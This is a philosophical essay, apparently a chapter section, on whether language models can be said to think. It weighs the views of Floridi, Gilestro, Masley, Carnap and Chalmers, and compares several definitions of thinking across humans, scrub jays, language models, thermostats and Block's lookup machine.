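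"It predicts the next word" usually fails the first condition because it doesn't distinguish between different ways of producing an answer. A model predicts the next word both when it completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" and when it completes "36 + 59 =" with "95", but it is probably remembering a phrase in the first case and may be working out a sum in the second. "It multiplies matrices" has the same problem.

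These descriptions also tend to fail the second condition, because they would be equally true of a model that solved every new problem and one that solved none. By contrast, researchers can change the questions to test whether a model has memorised the answers or can reason about the subject. They would expect it to fail in the first case and often succeed in the second.

Some facts about training and mechanism do compete with explanations that mention the mind. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of reports of conscious experience, which a model could have learned to produce from human writing. Similarly, Claude's training data contained many explanations of the school method of carrying the 1, so Claude could repeat one as its own account without having used the method.

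A mechanism counts against thinking when it explains a success without the step people thought was necessary. Hans did not need arithmetic once he had learned to watch for a head movement, and Block's machine does not need to reason because its table already contains every reply. A good explanation like this should also predict new failures, as Pfungst's did when he made Hans tap 20 instead of 13.

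Other critics argue that a mechanism is the wrong kind for thinking, for example because the model has no body. They have to assume that thinking requires a body, and Grzankowski and colleagues point out that such assumptions are often as controversial as the conclusion. The Dallas experiment needed no such assumption. Replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the mechanism was evidence that the model had made a two-step inference. If the answer had stayed the same, that would have been evidence against one.

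## Definitions made to fit: when the answer becomes trivial

People disagree about whether thinking requires a body, but they can argue about what a body contributes. Some other definitions of thinking leave nothing to argue about. If thinking is processing information to produce a response, then a thermostat thinks, because it measures the temperature of a room and switches on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees. A language model thinks too. If thinking is instead what conscious humans do when they turn something over in their minds, then machines, chimpanzees and scrub jays don't think, because they aren't human.

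People can define words as they like, so neither definition is a mistake in itself, but neither gives an informative answer. Saying that a language model thinks in the first sense means only that it has inputs and outputs, and saying that it doesn't think in the second sense means only that it isn't human. A definition has probably made the question trivial if we can answer it by knowing what kind of thing a system is, without finding out what it does or how.

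The computer scientist John McCarthy came close to the first definition in 1979, when he argued that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, such as "the room is too cold." He admitted that nobody needs to talk this way to understand a thermostat, but he wanted a simple first case in a series that ends with machines so complicated that people can hardly describe them any other way. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the thermostat's beliefs as a discovery about AI.

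Trivial exclusions are harder to spot, because people seldom state them openly. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, gives a historical example. Phillis Wheatley published a book of poems in 1773 while she was enslaved in Boston. Printers there had not believed that an African woman could have written them, so eighteen prominent Bostonians signed a statement that she had. Evidence could at least settle that question. But Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had already decided what an African could be. Jefferson did call the poems "below the dignity of criticism", which sounds like a judgement of their quality, but it also excused him from naming a fault that readers could check. (Gilestro compares only the form of the arguments and says that the wrongs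 done to enslaved people are not comparable to anything in the debate about AI.)

### Floridi's "agency without intelligence"

Gilestro's main modern example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) wrote that language models "do not think, reason or understand", because they work statistically on the form of a text, while people work on its meaning. He still thought ChatGPT's summary of *The Divine Comedy* was better than a mediocre student's, and he found the comparison with parrots only partly helpful, because language models put texts together in new ways. He concluded that humans have separated acting successfully from being intelligent. Unlike a sea wave, which also makes a difference to the world, ChatGPT can learn to make a better one, and in Floridi's view it needs no intelligence to do so.

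Gilestro sets out the argument like this:

1. Intelligence requires working with meanings.
2. Language models work only on the formal structure of texts.
3. Therefore language models are not intelligent.

He objects that once someone accepts both premises, nothing a language model does can count against the conclusion, because they will treat even a good answer as just sophisticated statistics. He considers the argument a tautology unless Floridi can support the second premise with criteria that evidence could prove wrong.

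This charge is a little too strong. The conclusion of every valid argument follows from its premises, so that alone is not a fault. Floridi's article also never defines intelligence, so the first premise is Gilestro's reconstruction, although it fits the contrast Floridi draws between form and meaning. Floridi also offered evidence. He wrote that language models invent references, make obvious factual mistakes and sometimes fail at trivial inferences. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, who must be Laura, it got the answer wrong. He took the mistake to illustrate a mechanism "understanding nothing" of what texts are about.

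Floridi's view is therefore more open to evidence than Gilestro suggests, but later evidence counts against it. If failing at simple inferences was a sign that the models work only on form, then succeeding at much harder ones is a sign that they don't. Floridi noted in 2023 that ChatGPT's answer about Laura had already changed, and later models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Anyone who still thinks the models work only on form must have another reason. The reason may be that the models learn from statistical patterns, but what a system learns from does not settle what it comes to represent. Othello-GPT, for example, learned only from lists of moves and still represented the board.

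Floridi also compares the models to lazy students who take a little from each of a dozen sources and hand in a coherent essay despite understanding little. Nobody doubts that such students can think, even though they deserve a low mark.

Floridi's later work raises the same difficulty. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), written with two colleagues, argues that language models get round the problem of connecting symbols with what they stand for, without solving it. Gilestro replies that this matters to whether the models are intelligent only if intelligence requires solving the problem. He considers the problem a legitimate subject for research, and says he would withdraw his charge if Floridi or a defender named a finding that would show a language model engaging with meaning.

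Moritz College of Law's notice for one of Floridi's lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, suggests asking what kind of agency AI has instead of debating whether it "really" thinks. That is a good question for lawmakers, who need to know what a system can do and who is responsible for it. But the notice also describes AI as acting without "genuine reasoning", so it still takes a side in that debate.

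### An absence that nobody could detect

Gilestro is suspicious of words such as "real" and "genuine" when people use them to deny that a machine thinks. He explains why with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's confidence. For a supposed essence of real intelligence, E, the rule can be written as:

odds of E after the evidence = odds of E before × P(evidence if E is present) / P(evidence if E is absent)

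Suppose E makes no difference to what a system does or to anything researchers could find inside it. Then the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, and the odds never change. Someone who starts out 90% sure that machines lack E will still be 90% sure after a machine passes every test anyone can think of.

Electrons are invisible too, but they affect the results of experiments, which gives physicists a reason to believe in them. Gilestro compares E to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, and would reject it by Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more things exist than necessary.

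The calculation shows that evidence cannot help decide whether a machine has E, but E may still exist. Someone who thinks E is conscious experience could accept the calculation and still be sure, from their own case, that E exists. Gilestro leaves consciousness aside, but he would ask this person why it belongs in a definition of intelligence.

### Does Gilestro's own definition pass?

Gilestro challenges sceptics to imagine that language models keep improving and to say at what point they would change their minds. He has three requirements for an acceptable criterion:

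1. Researchers could in principle test it and get a measurable result.
2. It applies equally to humans and animals, so meeting it would count as evidence of intelligence in them too.
3. The sceptic fixes it in advance and agrees to change the verdict if a system meets it.

It seems fair to hold Gilestro to the same standard. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. (He treats understanding and agency as separate, related concepts, so this isn't quite a definition of thinking.) He bases the definition partly on work by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a formula for intelligence in 2007:

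Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, and V is the reward the system can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula adds up the expected rewards from every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

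Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. Researchers can instead test a system on a sample of tasks, as Gilestro's first requirement allows, but somebody has to choose the tasks. Gilestro would also have to say how high a score is high enough, since even a thermostat might score slightly above zero.

Gilestro's definition does better on equal treatment, since he applies it to octopuses, crows and bees as well as to machines. In one experiment he describes, bumblebees watched a demonstrator move a ball to a target for a sugary reward. When the observers were alone, they rolled the closest ball, not the more distant one they had seen move. Gilestro's laboratory studies insect cognition, and he acknowledges that this gives him a professional stake. Deciding what counts as a wide range of environments is harder. A chatbot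 can do mathematics, write fiction and find mistakes in programs, but it does all of this in text. Gilestro counts these as different environments and grants that a sceptic might count them as one. It would be unfair to count every kind of writing as a new environment while counting a jay's entire woodland as a single one.

On the third requirement, Legg and Hutter published their definition long before ChatGPT, so they cannot have designed it to fit language models. But Gilestro already knew how well the models performed when he adopted it and decided how to count environments. He says that his opponents would have been proved right if researchers had found only circuits for memorised answers inside the models. That is the right kind of commitment, but he made it after researchers had found more than such circuits. He also suggests asking which failures should make people less willing to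 call a model intelligent. He could meet his own requirement by naming some unfamiliar tasks and a score low enough to change his mind.

Block's machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, raises a different problem. Gilestro writes that if intelligence is defined functionally, a system with all the functional markers is intelligent by definition, and that anyone who still denies it "real" intelligence has changed the meaning of the word. In conversation, Block's machine would have all those markers. Gilestro answers that nobody could build it. That protects his conclusions about real systems, but the imaginary machine would still count as intelligent under his definition, which is strange. Anyone who opened the machine would find the table, so denying that it is intelligent doesn't require appealing to an undetectable essence. Gilestro already treats facts about a system's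 mechanism as evidence of intelligence, so he could solve this problem by including mechanism in the definition.

### Five definitions and five cases

The table below compares five possible definitions of thinking by applying each to a person, a scrub jay, a language model, a thermostat and Block's machine. The third definition is Gilestro's definition of intelligence, used here for thinking.

| Definition | Human | Scrub jay | Language model | Thermostat | Block's machine |
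| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing information to produce a response | Yes: turns sights and sounds into actions | Yes: turns sights and memories into searches | Yes: turns one text into another | Yes: turns a temperature into a switch position | Yes: turns a sentence into a reply |
| What conscious humans do when they turn something over | Yes: it describes them | No: not human | No: not human | No: not human | No: not human |
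| Achieving goals flexibly in many environments, including new ones | Yes: copes with new places, jobs and people | Partly: flexible about hidden food, but less is known about other tasks | Largely, if different kinds of writing count as different environments | No: has one goal in one environment | Yes in conversation: has a sensible reply to everything |
| Combining separate facts to reach a conclusion that nobody supplied | Yes: works out that a restaurant is closed today | Probably: combines where its worms are with news of how fast they rot | Sometimes: combines Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin | Barely: compares one number with another | No: programmers supplied every reply |
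| Being aware of turning something over | Yes: people notice themselves doing it | Unknown: no accepted test without language | Unknown: it could have learned its reports from human writing | Presumably not: nothing suggests that it is aware of anything | Presumably not: nothing suggests that it is aware of anything |

Anyone could fill in the first two rows without reading any experiments. In the third and fourth rows, the verdicts on jays and language models depend on what researchers have found, so new results could change them. The last definition isn't trivial, since there may well be a fact about whether a jay is aware of its thoughts, but at present it gives no answer in the cases people disagree about.

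The fourth definition seems the most useful of the five, but even a pocket calculator meets it when it combines 36 and 59 to reach a total that nobody stored in it. One could accept that calculators think a little about numbers, or add a requirement that a thinker combine many kinds of facts or adjust when a new fact makes an old one irrelevant. The jays would meet the second requirement, since they stopped looking for worms after learning that worms rot faster than the birds had expected. Either requirement is fair if the person making it also applies it to animals and people, and doesn't drop it as soon as a language model meets it.

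By the fourth definition, a system may also think on some occasions and not on others. A person who says that Paris is the capital of France is usually just remembering it. The same is true of a language model, so a single yes-or-no answer for the whole system can be misleading.

### When it helps to assign a meaning

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a respectable way to give an old word a new meaning. Explication, as he called it, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for scientific use. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should also be exact, fruitful (meaning that it helps people state general laws) and as simple as those aims allow. One of his examples was "fish", which zoologists narrowed to exclude whales because they could discover more general truths about the narrower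 group.

Defining thinking as "processing information to produce a response" is simple but not fruitful, because thermostats, jays and language models share hardly anything beyond what they share with every other device with a sensor. Defining it as combining facts to reach a new conclusion is less exact but more fruitful. A system that can combine facts should also be able to handle combinations that are new to it, while one that relies on stored answers should fail.

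P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one does not solve a philosopher's puzzle about the everyday concept. He is right if the puzzle is what people ordinarily mean by "think". But people who ask whether a chatbot thinks often want to know whether it can work out something new, and a more exact concept helps them find out.

Some concepts are designed specifically for machines, such as the concept of knowledge that the philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed for language models. Such a concept can help people decide when to rely on a model's answers. It might, for example, distinguish a model that answers correctly however users phrase a question from one that is right only by luck. The danger is in confusing this new sense of "know" with the ordinary one. Showing that a model "knows" some medicine in the new sense does not settle whether it knows medicine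 as a doctor does.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has suggested saying that a system "quasi-believes" something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. This leaves open whether the system really believes it. Some people who discuss AI have informally extended the idea to "quasi-thinking", by which they in practice mean that a model consistently behaves as though it thinks. They make no claim about what thinking fundamentally is. The prefix lets two people who disagree about whether a chatbot has beliefs discuss what it will do.

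The term claims little, but it does rule some cases out. A model whose supposed belief disappears when a user rephrases the question does not quasi-believe much. "Quasi-" does not mean "fake", since people quasi-believe things too, though many readers will probably take it that way. The term's main limitation is that it ignores mechanism. Block's machine would quasi-think in conversation as well as anyone, so the term does not distinguish a model that worked out its answer from one that looked it up.

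Researchers who study animals use "functional" for a similar purpose, as in the "functional" teaching of meerkats. According to *Position*, the label means that a behaviour meets all the criteria for an ability other than those about the animal's mind. The caution was sensible with meerkats. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe found that playing recordings of older pups' begging calls made adults bring more live prey to a group whose pups were still young. The adults were apparently responding to the sound of the calls, not to what the pups knew. *Position* suggests the term "functional theory of mind" for language models that pass tests about other people's beliefs, until there is better evidence of how they pass them.

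"Functional" has another meaning in philosophy. Functionalists define a mental state by its role in producing behaviour and other mental states, so they count anything that plays the whole role of a belief as a belief. A researcher may call a model's theory of mind functional to admit that they don't know the mechanism, but a functionalist may read this as a claim that the model has a theory of mind. "Episodic-like", the term Clayton and Dickinson chose for scrub jays' memory, is less likely to cause this confusion.

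### Implications that stay with the word

Even a carefully defined word may suggest more than its definition. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina warned in 2019 that psychologically rich words, such as "understanding" and "theory of mind", need particular care when people apply them to AI, because they carry moral and practical implications. A redefinition does not remove these. Suppose a company defines "understands" as scoring at least 90% on a test and then advertises a medical chatbot that understands patients' symptoms. A patient will probably assume that it can also tell when a case is unusual and that it will ask about anything unclear. The company's definition, in a footnote, won't protect a patient who relies on those assumptions. (The makers of reasoning models created a similar problem when they labelled a stretch of text "thinking".)

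Gilestro cites Shevlin and Halina for the related point that people should apply these words consistently to animals and machines. Consistency can mean withholding a word as well as applying it. If a study of crows would need further controls before researchers could say the birds understand something, a study of chatbots needs them too.

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that when biologists say that fruit flies decide or that neurons prefer something, they can mean it literally, in the same sense as when they say it of people. She relies partly on mathematical models that scientists developed for humans and later used for other living things. In one, evidence for each option builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses. The model predicts that hard choices will take longer and lead to more mistakes. Experimenters found this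 pattern in fruit flies choosing between two strengths of the same smell.

If Figdor is right, scientists don't need a special sense of "decide" for flies. They have learned more about what deciding is, and so have discovered that more creatures do it. They didn't just stipulate that flies decide, because the flies could have failed to fit the model. But fitting an equation isn't enough to show that something decides. Very similar mathematics describes a grain of pollen drifting in a current, and pollen doesn't decide anything. The fly is different because the quantity building up in it is information about the smell, and the fly then acts on that information. Similarly, a formula that fits both a language model's answers and a person's would be more convincing if researchers could also find the corresponding steps inside the language model.

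Her view doesn't remove Shevlin and Halina's worry either. Someone who reads that a fly decides may still imagine it agonising over the choice, even if "decides" is literally true.

### Masley and what people infer from the word

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that refusing to say AI "thinks" or "understands" can also mislead people. Only humans and some animals lifted things before there were machines, and "computer" was once a job title for a person, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate or a laptop computes. Masley thinks humanlike language is harmful when it implies that AI has abilities it lacks. By the same reasoning, avoiding such language is harmful when it implies that AI can't do something it can.

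Masley claims that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on what Ned Block calls access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of the mind at once. Masley believes that current AI models can reproduce the parts of access consciousness that matter, and claims that they seem to have everything real thinking and understanding require. Masley does not claim that the models have experiences or can do all the thinking that humans can, and points out that people who cannot think as Einstein did can still think.

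Masley says that what AI does fits "my definition" of thinking, so a critic could suspect another definition made to fit. Masley's defence is that most leading theories of the mind support the claims, or at least make them likely enough to take seriously. This is a good way to avoid settling the question by definition, provided that Masley did not choose the theories for their conclusions. A sceptic who thinks reasoning requires felt experience will want an argument for the first claim before considering the second.

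Masley also imagines taking a current model back to 1960, and expects that serious people then would say someone had built a thinking machine. Gilestro imagines a language model arriving on a probe from another planet, with no record of how it was made, and suspects that many people would then find it more plausible that the model was intelligent. Both thought experiments are meant to show which criteria people would have accepted before they knew which systems would meet them. They are weaker as evidence about the models, since even ELIZA, which used simple rules to turn people's own words into replies, impressed some people in the 1960s. Gilestro also concedes that how a system was made is evidence about what it is doing.

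The most useful part of Masley's essay is its answer to the complaint that this debate is just semantics. Masley says that most people who deny that AI can "really think" draw further conclusions from this, such as that AI will never discover anything new, that it cannot plan and so is not very dangerous, or that it will fail when it has to extend a line of reasoning to an unfamiliar case. These are predictions about what AI will do, so they can be wrong, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have already refuted the first. Someone who says only that AI cannot think because it isn't alive has made no prediction that a proof could refute.

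### Banning the word

To find out whether a disagreement is only about a word, Chalmers suggests in "Verbal Disputes" (2011) banning the word and seeing whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about that was part of the original argument.

A story from William James illustrates this. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He is north of it, then east, south and west, but he is never behind its back. Once the people arguing have to describe this without using "go round", they find that they agree about everything that happened.

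Suppose one person says that a chatbot can't think because only living things think, and another replies that it has just solved a hard problem. If they restate their claims without the word "think", they will agree that the chatbot isn't alive and that it solved the problem. If they have nothing to add, they were only disagreeing about what "think" means. But if the first person adds that only living things can solve problems unlike any they have met before, the two may still disagree, and they can look for a problem new to the chatbot to test the claim.

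Floridi and Gilestro would have to give up more words, including "intelligent", "understand" and "genuine", because otherwise they could carry on the same argument with a synonym. They would still disagree about whether anything inside a language model stands for the things its words are about. They might also disagree about whether models will keep failing suddenly on simple questions, as Floridi said they did in 2023, and researchers can investigate both issues.

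The method has limits. Chalmers thinks that some concepts may be so basic that people cannot restate their disagreement in simpler terms, and conscious experience could be one of them. If one person says that it feels like something to work out a sum and that a chatbot has no such feeling, banning "think" will not end the dispute, and no existing test will either. A verbal dispute can also have practical consequences. Two hospital managers may agree completely on what a chatbot can do and still argue over whether to tell patients that it "thinks about" their symptoms. Dijkstra's comparison with a swimming submarine applies to their dispute, since they have nothing left to learn about the chatbot, but they would still benefit from finding out how patients will interpret the phrase.
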